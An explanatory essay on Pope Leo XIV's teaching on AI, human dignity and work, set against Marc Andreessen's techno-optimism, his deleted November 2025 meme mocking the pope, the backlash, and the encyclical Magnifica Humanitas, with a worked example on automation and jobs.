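# Pope Leo XIV's AI warnings and Marc Andreessen's deleted meme

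## What Leo XIV and Marc Andreessen had said about AI before November 2025

Pope Leo XIV and the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree about who should have a say in how artificial intelligence (AI) develops. Their disagreement became public in November 2025, when the pope asked the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment and Andreessen mocked him for it on X with a meme he later deleted. Both men had already addressed AI, Andreessen in a manifesto published in October 2023 and Leo two days after his election in May 2025.

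Leo, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago, became the 267th pope on 8 May 2025, according to the Vatican (2025). He is the first pope from the United States and spent about two decades of his earlier career in Peru. A pope can teach a very large audience but has no legal power over technology companies.

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first widely used web browsers, and later the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Others in the industry read his essays closely. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he "often says out loud what other technologists and investors think", and Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, listened to him.

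### Rerum Novarum and Catholic social doctrine

An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and one of the most important documents he issues. Catholics usually date their social doctrine, the Church's teaching on society, work and the economy, from *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical about the industrial working class. In it, he wrote that a few very rich men had laid on the labouring poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself". The old craft guilds had gone, nothing had replaced them, and workers faced their employers alone.

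Leo XIII rejected the socialist proposal to abolish private property as unjust and especially harmful to workers, whose savings are only their wages in another form. He wanted more people to own property, but he was also unwilling to leave wages to the market, and his reasoning resembles an argument Leo XIV would later make about AI. Employers held that a wage is fair if the worker has agreed to it. Leo XIII replied that labour is both personal and necessary. If it were only personal, a man could sell his strength for any price he liked, because it is his own. But he also needs his wages to live, so if he accepts too little for fear of something worse, he is "the victim of force and injustice", even though he agreed. Leo XIII concluded that employers must pay at least enough for a frugal worker to live decently.

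Leo XIII therefore called for shorter hours, especially for miners, no factory work for children until their bodies and minds were ready for it, and more workers' unions. He held that public authority had to step in when a class of people suffered harm that nothing else could prevent, but that the law should go no further than the remedy required. On hours and wages, he preferred that boards and associations try first. Fortune (2026) calls his support for unions radical for a time when employers and police often put them down by force, and credits the encyclical with a movement of entrepreneurs who tried to change the economic system from inside.

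Leo XIV uses two terms from this tradition throughout his statements on AI. Human dignity is the worth every person has simply by existing, whatever they can do or produce. Leo XIII used the idea against employers who "misuse men as though they were things in the pursuit of gain". The common good means the social conditions that allow all people and groups to flourish, rather than the gain of some, and Leo XIII held that the state's proper business was to serve it.

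### Antiqua et Nova

The Church had already applied both ideas to AI before Leo's election. In January 2025, in the last months of Francis's papacy, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, pointed out that its title echoes that of *Rerum Novarum*. The note begins with a dispute over the word "intelligence". AI researchers tend to define intelligence by function, so a system is intelligent if it produces the right responses, however it arrives at them. In the Catholic account, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships with others, conscience and the desire for truth, and AI imitates some of its products.

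The Vatican drew a practical worry from this philosophical dispute. If a mind is only what it can produce, it becomes natural to value people by the work they can do, and an unconscious patient or a frail old person counts for little. The Catholic idea of dignity is meant to rule out that inference.

In the note, the Vatican gave thanks for the "countless evils" that technology has remedied, and saw promise for AI in farming, education and medicine. It also held that technology is never neutral, because developers and owners build their own view of human beings into what they make. It worried about the power of a few large companies, and used Francis's phrase "technocratic paradigm" for the belief that every problem has a technological solution. It said AI could create jobs and free people for more inventive tasks, but could also strip workers of their skills, put them under automated surveillance,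 and in time leave human labour with little economic value.

### Leo's statements, May to October 2025

On 10 May the new pope explained his choice of name to the cardinals. In *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* (2025), Leo XIV said he chose it mainly because Leo XIII had addressed the social question during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now offered its teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". He said no more about AI that day, but the comparison committed him to treating it as a question about workers and justice, while much of the public argument was about what AI could do.

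His first longer text on AI was the *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference* (2025), dated 17 June and sent to a conference in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance. *Pope: Intelligence is seeking life's true meaning, not having reams of data*, a report carried by the US bishops' conference, lists speakers from Google, IBM, Anthropic and Palantir. Leo XIV called AI "an exceptional product of human genius" and, borrowing from Francis, "above all else a tool". He wrote that tools get much of their moral force from the intentions of the people who use them. This is slightly at odds with *Antiqua et Nova*, which holds that a product already contains its makers' values before anyone uses it. Leo partly addressed this by adding that a tool also points back to the intelligence that crafted it.

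He then wrote that no generation has had such quick access to information, but that access to data is something less than intelligence, which "involves the person's openness to the ultimate questions of life". He took those words from *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note he cited three times. He was also worried about what AI might do to children's intellectual and neurological development, though he offered no evidence for the neurological part. *Antiqua et Nova* is more concrete about the young. It describes systems that give students answers they should be working out themselves, and children who come to see teachers as dispensers of information.

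The July message was more political. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's Secretary of State, signed it on Leo's behalf for the AI for Good summit, which a United Nations agency organises in Geneva. In *Message of the Holy Father, signed by the Cardinal Secretary of State* (2025), Leo called for "regulatory frameworks centered on the human person" and for coordinated local and global governance of AI. He said that responsibility begins with those who develop and manage the systems and that the people who use them share it.

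Several sentences in the July message follow the Vatican's January note, *Antiqua et Nova*, almost word for word, without naming it. *Antiqua et Nova* said that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", meaning the practice of judging, before and during a piece of work, whether its ends and means are good. The July message drops the word "currently", which turns a remark about the AI of early 2025, which progress might overturn, into a claim about AI as such. Perhaps someone was only tightening the prose, and the January note already held elsewhere that only a human being can be a moral agent. But the stronger claim is philosophical, and a machine that gave excellent moral advice would not by itself refute it.

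Leo was blunter in an interview with Elise Ann Allen (2025), a correspondent for the Catholic news site Crux, for a biography published in Spanish in September. Asked what role the Church could play in AI, he said it has to speak up if people come to think the digital world is everything and the very rich invest in AI while "totally ignoring the value of human beings and of humanity". He said the danger was that "we will become pawns, or left by the wayside".

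The charge is harsh, and Leo neither named an investor nor said how he knew what investors ignore. His phrasing was loose, as speech often is, and leaves unclear whether he meant all of them. But the charge fits a broader complaint about wealth. In the same round of interviews, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2025), he objected to the gap between executives' and workers' pay and mentioned forecasts that Elon Musk would become the first trillionaire.

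Much of his concern in the interview was about jobs. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025) quotes him calling a world that automates everything and leaves only a few people with the means to live well "a huge problem coming down the line". He said this had been in the back of his mind when he chose his name. He told Allen that work matters to dignity because it lets people use their gifts, offer something to the world and support a family. This is in some tension with the idea that dignity does not depend on what anyone produces. The usual Catholic answer is that work expresses a person's dignity but is not its source, so losing a job takes away something important without reducing the person's worth.

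He also told Allen that he was "not at all against artificial intelligence", and said it had done great things in medicine. But he refused a proposal for an AI version of himself that would hold audiences online. On 9 October, he returned to the subject of deception when he spoke to media representatives at the Vatican. The Catholic Herald's *Pope warns media about AI's role in 'ancient art of lying'* (2025) reports that he urged journalists to be a bulwark against lying and junk news that AI helps to spread.

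### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website on 16 October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. Its first sentence is "We are being lied to" (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein*). He says the lies are that technology takes jobs, lowers wages, increases inequality and is always about to ruin everything.

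Andreessen uses "techno-optimism" to mean the belief that technology and markets are the main source of human progress and that nobody should slow them down. He calls the two working together the techno-capital machine, an engine of "perpetual material creation, growth, and abundance". Accelerationism is the narrower idea that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that attempts to slow it do harm. 404 Media, a technology news site, traced his links to the online movement effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He had the acronym in his Twitter handle, linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, and shared its picture of a struggle between accelerationists and "decels", people who want to slow down.

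In the best-known passage, which TechRadar quotes at length, Andreessen argues that AI can fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire". He concludes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths an earlier AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

Andreessen's claim that delay causes deaths is stronger than his conclusion that it is murder. If a technology will save lives, delaying it does mean more deaths, and people who call for caution do not always count them. But Andreessen leaves out the deaths that a hasty release might cause. That is reasonable only if they would be few, which his opponents dispute. "Murder" also normally implies an intention to kill, which someone asking for another safety test does not have. A defender could drop the word and still argue that delay causes deaths, but would then have to count the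 deaths from haste too.

The manifesto has a section on enemies, which Andreessen describes as bad ideas rather than bad people. VentureBeat picked out two of them: ESG, the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies, and "trust and safety", the industry's term for work against abuse on its platforms. The list also includes social responsibility, existential risk, risk management and tech ethics. Andreessen presents them all as names for a decades-old campaign against technology and life. He made moral claims himself, including an accusation of murder, but he objected to ethics as a separate activity, with its own specialists, that stands outside the work and can hold it up.

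Reactions to the manifesto at the time were mixed. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) treats most of it as a plain statement of faith in technology and dislike of regulation, and objects mainly to the ending. Meyer (2023) was more critical in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto was two years old when Leo's post appeared, so it is evidence of what Andreessen thought in 2023. But on 1 January 2026 his firm, a16z, re-posted a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defend it.

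### Invention and restraint

Leo and Andreessen had fairly similar views of invention itself. Leo called AI a product of human genius, and *Antiqua et Nova* presents science and technology as a way people work with God to perfect creation. Andreessen leaves God out, but he too puts human beings at the centre. Jones (2023) quotes him looking forward to a population of 50 billion or more, and boasting that humans no longer cower before the lightning because "the lightning works for us".

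Leo and Andreessen disagreed about who may judge the results of technology and who may restrain it. VentureBeat summarised Andreessen as believing that technological progress driven by free markets will invariably make society better. The Vatican had warned against almost exactly this assumption, that goodness and truth "automatically flow from technological and economic power". Leo wanted everyone from developers and managers to users and governments to share in judging technology, and to be held to a standard above efficiency. Leo XIII had treated wages in the same way, holding that employers and workers may bargain but that their agreement must also meet a higher standard.

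In the Geneva message, Leo asked for rules, not a pause or a general slowdown. This sets him apart from the people Andreessen seems to have had most in mind when he wrote about murder. Axios described the AI debate of 2023 as a split between people who wanted development paused or heavily restricted and optimists who opposed limits, with a third group who thought both sides were selling hype. Leo fits none of these groups well. An accelerationist could still answer that even good rules slow development and can delay medicines. *Rerum Novarum* has a principle for such cases, that the law should do no more than the remedy requires, but in his statements up to October 2025 Leo had not worked out how much regulation that would allow for AI.

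## The pope's post, Andreessen's meme and its deletion

The words Andreessen mocked came from a letter Leo wrote to the Builders AI Forum, a two-day meeting of people who build AI products for the Catholic Church, held at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome. Leo dated the letter 3 November 2025, and David Nazar, a Jesuit priest, read it aloud at the forum on Friday 7 November. Leo posted a few sentences of it on X the same day. Andreessen reposted them with a picture on Saturday and deleted the post before the weekend was over.

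### The message and the post

Many investors and company founders attended the forum. Catholic News Service's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025) reports that about 200 people registered, including software engineers, venture capital partners and bishops, with Microsoft, Palantir and Goldman Sachs on the list. About half of the attendees joined a workshop on building and scaling Catholic AI. According to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025), Longbeard, which makes the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, sponsored the forum, and young Catholic entrepreneurs pitched their products to investors on the sidelines. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, also spoke, and an MIT researcher nearly broke down as he retold her story.

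In the full letter, the Vatican's *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum”* (2025), Leo is warm about technology. He writes that AI springs "from the creative capacity that God has entrusted to us", and that innovation can therefore be a way of taking part in God's creation. For this reason, he says, it "carries an ethical and spiritual weight", and every design choice expresses some view of what human beings are. He calls on all builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment and to develop systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. He also suggests building algorithms for Catholic education, tools for compassionate healthcare, and platforms that tell the Christian story well.

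On X, Leo kept the sentences about creation, ethical weight and moral discernment. He cut the sentence about God-given creativity and the words "as such", which in the letter make the dignity of invention the reason for its moral weight. The post states both ideas without that link. He also removed the suggestions for builders and every sign that he was writing to a gathering of Catholic founders. The post therefore read like an address to the whole industry, which was reasonable because he had also addressed "all builders of AI" in the letter. Leo reused the message in paragraph 111 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* the following May.

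Andreessen would perhaps not have liked the whole letter better than the post. It is more encouraging, but in it Leo also says that the work "must be a profoundly ecclesial endeavor", meaning a work of the Church, and that it should serve evangelisation. A secular investor has no reason to accept either. In the post, Leo made neither claim and requested nothing from governments. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen Deletes Post Criticizing the Pope After Backlash* (2025) describes Leo as calling for "ethical guardrails", which is a little misleading, because he asked builders to use their own judgment and proposed no rule or delay. The post Andreessen mocked was among Leo's mildest statements, whereas in his July message to the Geneva summit Leo had asked for regulation.

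### The picture of the GQ interviewer

Andreessen's picture came from an interview that GQ, the men's magazine, had published on 4 November. Its features director, Katherine Stoeffel, asked the actress Sydney Sweeney about an advertisement for American Eagle jeans with the tagline "Sydney Sweeney has great jeans". The tagline punned on "genes", and some viewers had heard a hint of eugenics in it, while others, including President Trump, had praised the advertisement. Stoeffel summarised the critics' view, that white people shouldn't joke about genetic superiority, and offered Sweeney a chance to talk about it. Sweeney answered that when she had an issue she wanted to speak about, "people will hear".

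Know Your Meme's *Sydney Sweeney and Katherine Stoeffel GQ Interview* reports that clips spread on 6 November and that within hours X users had made a two-panel template contrasting Stoeffel's half-smile with Sweeney's level stare. The mostly right-wing users who spread it used Stoeffel to represent people who press others to disavow something, and Sweeney to represent people who refuse. The publicist Lulu Cheng Meservey called the exchange a "total aesthetic victory" for Sweeney. Elon Musk posted an AI animation in which Sweeney tells the interviewer "You are so cringe". Gizmodo later reported that Andreessen had begun putting the still of Stoeffel over "just about everything he didn't like".

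On 8 November Andreessen put the meme over Leo's post. The template mocks Stoeffel, so he was probably casting Leo as the interviewer, trying to get someone to state approved opinions. Christopher Hale understood it in much the same way. In *Pope Leo Confronts AI That Lured Teen to Suicide*, published in his newsletter about the pope, Letters from Leo, he wrote that Andreessen had dismissed Leo's ethical tone as "woke" nagging. Gizmodo's first article instead took Stoeffel's sceptical look to be Andreessen's own reaction to the pope. Hale also mentions a "snarky caption", while Gizmodo, one of whose editors saw the post before it disappeared, describes only the picture.

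### The backlash and the deletion

The best-known reply, from a startup founder who posts as @growing_daniel, was "Don't mock the pope", and more than 8,100 people liked it over three days. Andreessen's post had about 2,600 likes after ten hours, and Leo's passed 34,000 in four days. Gizmodo found the complaints hard to sum up because some Christians were offended for their leader, while other users just thought Andreessen was talking nonsense again.

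Andreessen deleted the post. He also unfollowed several people, including the musician Grimes, who had praised Leo's words as "one of the most important things ever said". The unfollowing was mostly symbolic, since he still followed about 27,700 accounts.

Accounts differ on how much Andreessen deleted. Louisa Clarence-Smith, in *The first American pope has emerged as one of the most lucid*, mentions a single post. The X user @ns123abc claimed that he had removed "all tweets mocking the Pope", and others on X described a whole page of posts, or several days of them, apparently including an AI video of the pope. These accounts can all be true, because reporters had little reason to mention any post except the one that made news. But the larger claims depend on what users remembered seeing.

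Andreessen probably deleted his post late on 8 November. @ns123abc announced the deletion that day, and a screenshot described by Know Your Meme shows the post still up after ten hours, although nss magazine reported that it came down "a few hours later".

One user remarked that they had never seen Andreessen delete an entire page of tweets, but he had wiped his whole account nine years earlier, in September 2016 (Mount, 2016, *Marc Andreessen Just Added His Name to the Twitter-Quitter List*). A mass deletion by him is therefore weak evidence of regret.

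Andreessen had apologised for an earlier post. In February 2016, after Indian regulators banned a free mobile internet service of the kind Facebook was offering, he tweeted that anti-colonialism had been "economically catastrophic for the Indian people for decades". Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rebuked him, although Andreessen sat on the company's board. *Marc Andreessen Just Ended His Two-Week Twitter Vacation* (Huddleston, 2016) reports that he quickly apologised, deleted the tweet and stayed off Twitter for about two weeks. In November 2025 he deleted the meme without apologising. Gizmodo reported that his firm did not answer its request for comment, and he does not appear to have explained the meme or its removal since.

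Leo did not respond to Andreessen either. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, quoted another of Leo's statements on AI in its press release of 10 November, *ICYMI* (2025), and presented it as Leo declining to "take the bait". In the statement, Leo credited technology with "significant benefits" and asked everyone to give priority to human dignity and the common good. He had been making both points since the spring, and the quoted words do not refer to Andreessen.

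### Critics and defenders

Many of the critics thought Andreessen had shown contempt for responsibility itself. Daniel Eth, a researcher on AI risk, wrote on X that Andreessen was "so dogmatically against working on decreasing risks from AI" that he would now mock a pope for asking builders to think morally. Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with a large following, saw a wider fashion for "vice signaling", in which people who once sat through an annoying moral lecture conclude that virtue itself is obsolete. Roon thought even virtue signaling was better, because people who do it "at least pretend" to care.

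Others took the post as evidence about a whole class of people. Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, accused "Silicon Valley's self-styled God-Kings" of lashing out at anyone who questions them. Hale called the refusal to recognise any moral authority above profit and power the industry's "original sin", a phrase he had already used in the title of his first Letters from Leo article on the episode, on 10 November. Both also cited Peter Thiel, another billionaire investor, who had been lecturing about the Antichrist, but two outspoken men are a small sample of an industry.

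The startup founder Daniel Francis made a more concrete complaint, writing that Andreessen "primarily funds gambling apps, cheating apps, and bot farms". "Primarily" looks like an exaggeration, as Andreessen's firm has also backed OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral. But the objection doesn't depend on that word, and it gives moral discernment a practical meaning for investors, who exercise it or fail to when they choose which companies to fund.

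@growing_daniel argued along the same lines on 11 November on TBPN, a daily live show about the technology business. According to TBPN's description of the interview, he urged people to build things that benefit society and criticised investors who put profit first. An automated summary, TBPN Digest's *Growing Daniel* (2025), adds that the speakers held Andreessen to a higher standard than anonymous accounts because of his influence. They also considered a reasonable reply on his behalf, that popes are not infallible about politics or regulation and that Catholics may argue with them. They accepted this but rightly thought it irrelevant here, because Leo took no position on regulation in his post. The reply would have more force against Leo's Geneva message.

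In a TBPN clip that also drew attention, one of the hosts said that people shouldn't "just throw 'decel'", the accelerationists' insult, at someone who points out a negative externality, meaning a harm that a product does to people who neither make nor buy it. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, was heartened to hear this from a prominent pro-technology show. He added that demands to "let the innovators innovate" now sounded "retro" to him. Both men, without asking for a slowdown, were objecting to the habit of treating people as opponents of technology for naming a harm, which Leo had not even done in his post.

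Gizmodo thought Andreessen's defenders on the platform might have outnumbered his critics. Some offered little beyond abuse of the pope, whom one called a "commie traitor". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, called Andreessen "brilliant and principled" and said he could back up his ideas in depth. That may be true, but it is a defence of Andreessen himself, and he had not put forward any ideas on this occasion.

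Dan Elton, a scientist who writes about AI, defended the posts as funny and light-hearted. He was dismayed that Andreessen had given in to what he saw as a culture hostile to free speech, and asked what people could still laugh at if they couldn't joke about the pope. As far as anyone knows, nobody forced Andreessen to delete anything, and criticism of a joke is speech too. But Elton was complaining about social pressure, and there was plenty of it. One user boasted that "enough bullying" had got the tweets removed. Elton would have had a good case if the only objection to Andreessen had been that popes are off limits, which is close to the literal meaning of "Don't mock the pope".

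Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, doubted the critics' motives. He guessed that almost none of the people who had "furiously defended the pope last night" went to Mass on Sunday morning, and concluded that they were playing "status games". Some surely were, but people can agree with a pope about engineering ethics without believing in the sacraments. One agnostic user quoted by Gizmodo trusted Leo far more than Andreessen. Even if Solana's guess is correct, it doesn't settle whether Leo was right.

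### Whether Andreessen was rejecting morality

Eth's criticism assumes that Andreessen was mocking the content of the post, but Andreessen may only have been mocking the act of preaching. A person can think that builders ought to consider right and wrong and still resent hearing it from a pope.

The way the meme was used supports the milder reading. People aimed it at those who demand a public show of the right opinions, and Andreessen attached it to so many things that week that it can't have been a precise objection to any of them. He also uses moral language himself, as when he talks of murder in the manifesto.

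But Leo's post is a poor example of a demand for approved opinions, because he accused nobody and left the judging to the builders. If that counts as nagging, almost any way of raising the subject probably would too. Andreessen was also hostile to this kind of talk two years before the meme, when he listed tech ethics as an enemy in his manifesto. Roon's remark about lectures suggests how irritation at moralists can turn into a dislike of the subject itself.

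Andreessen could have explained his meaning in a sentence. He was most likely objecting to being lectured, and he probably takes almost any moral request that outsiders make of the industry as a lecture. This is a narrower fault than contempt for morality, though the difference may matter little in practice to someone trying to persuade him.

### Whether the technology industry turned on him

Some critics thought the weekend had changed Andreessen's standing. One user marvelled that a single bad joke had turned "legit all of tech Twitter" against him, but thought most of the damage came from the blocking, unfollowing and deleting afterwards. Eth suggested that many people in technology already disliked Andreessen but were afraid to criticise a powerful investor when few others did. In his account, once enough of them spoke up at the same time, each faced less risk and more joined in.

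This is plausible, and it would explain how a small provocation could set off a large reaction, but it is difficult to test with posts from one weekend. The quotations that circulated afterwards were the ones people found striking enough to share, and people who post about technology on X are not the same group as the technology industry. Gizmodo's impression that defenders may have been the larger group counts against the explanation. Hale reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had supported Leo, but presented him as breaking ranks with other technology billionaires.

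Andreessen's firm continued to do business as before. On 10 November TBPN ran an episode titled "Silicon Valley vs The Vatican", whose guests included the head of Gamma, an AI company that had just raised $68 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Two months later, TBPN's *a16z's $15B Raise, Tim Cook Exit Rumors, Meta Goes Nuclear* (2026) covered the firm's $15 billion in new funds and featured four of its partners. Andreessen also became an adviser to the president. *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

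Money and appointments are an imperfect measure of what Andreessen's peers think of him. Investors put money into a fund because they expect a return, and some of the $15 billion may have been promised before November. A founder can dislike Andreessen and still take his money. Eth's theory would be better supported by examples of people who had kept quiet about Andreessen before that weekend and continued to criticise him in the months after it, particularly people who might one day need his money.

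## The encyclical Magnifica Humanitas on AI, human dignity and work

On 5 December 2025, four weeks after Andreessen deleted the meme, Leo spoke at the Vatican to a conference on AI run by a Catholic foundation and an alliance of Catholic universities. In *Address of the Holy Father* (2025), he asked how to ensure that AI serves the common good and that people do not use it only "to accumulate wealth and power in the hands of a few". He said that "the paralyzing idea that its development follows an inevitable path" was weakening people's confidence that they could guide AI.

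Leo did not argue the point at length, but he needs only a modest version of it. Nobody is likely to un-invent AI, but who owns it, what its makers design it to do and how quickly employers adopt it are still undecided. Andreessen sometimes sounds as if he thinks AI's path is inevitable. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he wrote that AI is "like air" and that only totalitarian oppression could stop its spread. But he also wrote that AI will accelerate "if we let it", and he would have no need to campaign against regulation if he thought the path was fixed.

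In the same address, Leo said that human dignity lies in "our ability to reflect, choose freely, love unconditionally" and form real relationships. Taken literally, this would exclude a newborn or a patient in a coma. In his encyclical five months later, he gave dignity a firmer basis in the belief that every person is an image of God, whatever their abilities.

### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, and published it ten days later (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He writes that technology is not in itself "a force antagonistic to humanity" and that it has greatly improved living conditions (paragraph 4). He is more worried about who controls it. States used to guide most innovation, but its main drivers are now private and often transnational, with more resources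 than many governments (5). Leo XIII could ask the state to restrain employers because the state was clearly the stronger party, but Leo XIV is less sure that it still is. He asks for "adequate regulatory tools", but adds that people must also ask who holds the power and how they use it.

He then compares two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction" build a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up unable to understand one another (7). In Jerusalem, Nehemiah gives each family a section of the ruined wall to rebuild, listens to their worries and coordinates the work (8). Leo wants AI to be built more like the wall. A defender of free markets might also prefer Nehemiah's many builders to Babel's single project, and might think competing companies already resemble them. But Nehemiah's families all had a part in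 the work, whereas Leo says most people today are only "watching and waiting" (6).

### Technology, responsibility and power

Leo starts from the claim, also made in *Antiqua et Nova*, that technology is never neutral, because its design embodies choices (9, 104). Suppose a company builds software to rank job applicants. Someone has to decide what counts as a good applicant. If they favor people who have never taken time off work, the software will mark down parents and people who have been ill, whatever the recruiter using it intends.

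Andreessen wrote in 2023 that technology is a tool, and that people can use any tool for good or bad. This is more true of general-purpose systems such as chatbots than of ranking programs, because chatbots leave more to their users. But a chatbot's developers still choose what it learns from and what it refuses to do.

Leo also keeps to the Vatican's earlier view that AI imitates some functions of intelligence without understanding (98–99). Like his claim about machines and moral discernment, this is philosophical, so how well a machine performs can't prove or refute it. Andreessen partly agrees. He wrote that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and took this as a reason not to fear it. Leo is more interested in responsibility, and holds that someone must answer for AI's decisions (105).

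Responsibility for a machine's decision can be hard to assign. When software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the bank's data. A law could name the responsible party in advance, and legislators could pass it without first settling what machines understand.

In paragraph 106, Leo says that a slower pace can be a form of responsible care. This goes further than his Geneva message and directly conflicts with Andreessen's manifesto. But Leo's claim requires only that some delays, such as the time a hospital takes to test a new diagnostic system, prevent more harm than they cause.

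Leo also thinks alignment, the work of making AI systems follow intended human goals and values, is not enough if a few people choose the values (107). A perfectly aligned system would still do what its owners wanted, and everyone else would have to live with the results.

Andreessen had made a similar complaint in his 2023 essay. He warned that "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" was trying to decide what AI may say, and that this could matter more than anything else ever had. He meant people who work on alignment and content moderation, while Leo is worried about whoever holds technological power, which would include investors like Andreessen. As a remedy, Andreessen wanted fewer restrictions on what AI may say and more competition between companies. Leo had asked in December for wide participation that gives a hearing to "even the most humble", though it is hard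 to see how millions of people could help choose a model's values except through governments or other institutions that act for them.

Leo then calls for "disarming" AI (110). He evidently means more than taking AI out of weapons, because he deals with AI weapons separately in chapter five, where he also writes of a need to disarm words. The call comes in a chapter on technology and dominance, so he most likely wants people to stop using AI to overpower others, whether in war, business or politics. Andreessen ended his 2023 essay by urging the opposite. He called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all and proposed that the West adopt Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose." A country that disarms alone may lose, so Leo's proposal would need agreements between rivals, and chapter five accordingly defends diplomacy and multilateralism.

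Paragraph 111 restates the sentences on moral discernment that Andreessen had mocked. The encyclical first gives the reasons for them: designers make choices that affect other people, machines can't answer for the results, and few people have a say. Leo also gave the sentences much more authority by putting them in an encyclical. He may not have been answering Andreessen, since popes often reuse their own earlier statements.

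In paragraphs 115–117 Leo objects to transhumanism, the project of using technology to take human beings beyond their natural limits. He treats limits as part of what makes people human, and says that the authentic "more than human" comes through grace, God's free gift. A secular reader has no reason to accept the claim about grace, but the claim about limits supports a non-religious worry that a society which sees limits as defects may come to value disabled and elderly people less. Transhumanists can reply that medicine has always pushed back human limits, and that wanting to cure blindness doesn't imply contempt for blind people. Leo himself has praised medical uses of AI, so he needs some way to distinguish healing people from trying to escape human limits, which will be hard in cases such as slowing ageing.

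### What Leo says about work

Leo discusses work in chapter four, alongside truth and freedom, starting with its value and then turning to unemployment. He thinks work is a way for people to use their gifts and contribute, as well as a source of income, as he had told his biographer in 2025. On this view, a person who loses a job to AI and receives the same income from the state has still lost a way to contribute.

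He then discusses an economy that values dignity, followed by families and young people, who need what he calls "the social conditions for hope". His standard for companies appears earlier, in the story of Babel, where he condemns efforts that sacrifice "human dignity for efficiency" (7). By that standard, lower costs alone don't justify dismissing people, though a company that automates dangerous or exhausting jobs may serve both dignity and efficiency.

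In addressing states, Leo asks for regulatory tools in paragraph 5 and relies on the principles of Catholic social doctrine set out in chapter two. One is the universal destination of goods, the teaching that God meant the world's goods for everyone, so private property carries obligations to others. It gives Leo a reason to care how the profits of AI are shared, even if their owners earned them fairly. Another is subsidiarity, which holds that larger bodies should support smaller ones without taking over what the smaller ones can do themselves. A government following it might help unions and employers negotiate the introduction of AI before imposing terms of its own. Leo XIII took much the same approach to hours and wages.

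### Andreessen's argument about jobs

Andreessen thinks most of this worry about unemployment is mistaken. In the June 2023 essay he claims that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will", and he blames the worry on the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to divide between people and machines. He argues that a firm that can produce more with less lowers its prices, so its customers have money left over to spend on other things, which creates new industries and jobs. He says wages rise as well, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete to hire them.

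History gives him considerable support. Writing for Andreessen's firm in May, George (2026) restated the argument in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*. The share of American workers in farming fell from about a third in the early twentieth century to about 2 percent in 2017, and the rest found other work. Travel agencies employ roughly half as many people as in 2000, but the remaining workers' pay has risen from 87 percent of average weekly earnings to 99 percent. George admits that there will be "painful transitions" and favours retraining. His firm profits when companies adopt AI, which is a reason to check his examples, though the decline of farm work is well known.

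The economist Baker (2026) writes in *On the Money* that American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 without mass unemployment. He credits the institutions and laws of the time with spreading the gains. His account supports Andreessen's view on the number of jobs and Leo's view that sharing the gains requires more than the market.

### An example with numbers

Whether AI raises employment in an industry depends on how much more its customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 reports a year at $10 each, and each report takes one hour of work, so the firm needs 1,000 hours of labour. AI then cuts the work to half an hour per report, and the price falls to $5.

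If sales rise to 1,500 reports, the firm needs 750 hours, a quarter less than before, even though it sells 50 percent more. At 2,000 reports it needs 1,000 hours again, so employment rises only if sales more than double. At 3,000 reports, for example, it needs 1,500 hours.

Andreessen would point out that this firm's customers can spend their savings elsewhere. When it sells 1,500 reports at $5, they spend $7,500 instead of $10,000 and have $2,500 left for other things. If other industries also use an hour of labour for every $10 of sales, that money pays for 250 hours of work, which exactly replaces the hours lost. If they have automated too, and use half as much labour per dollar, it pays for only 125. The people who lose work writing reports may also be unable to do the new jobs, or may live far away from them.

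The example assumes that the firm passes on the whole saving. A firm with few competitors could keep the price higher and take more profit, and some of the money may go to the company that supplies the AI. In a model applied to 41 countries, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) makes a related distinction between a firm's overall productivity gain and the changes in tasks, which differ between types of worker. A firm can therefore grow while some of its employees lose out.

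George concedes in a footnote that demand for some goods has a limit, since few households want a third car. He thinks it is absurd to suppose that demand for thinking is near its limit. He is probably right, but AI may meet much of the new demand, so more demand for thinking may not mean more work for people.

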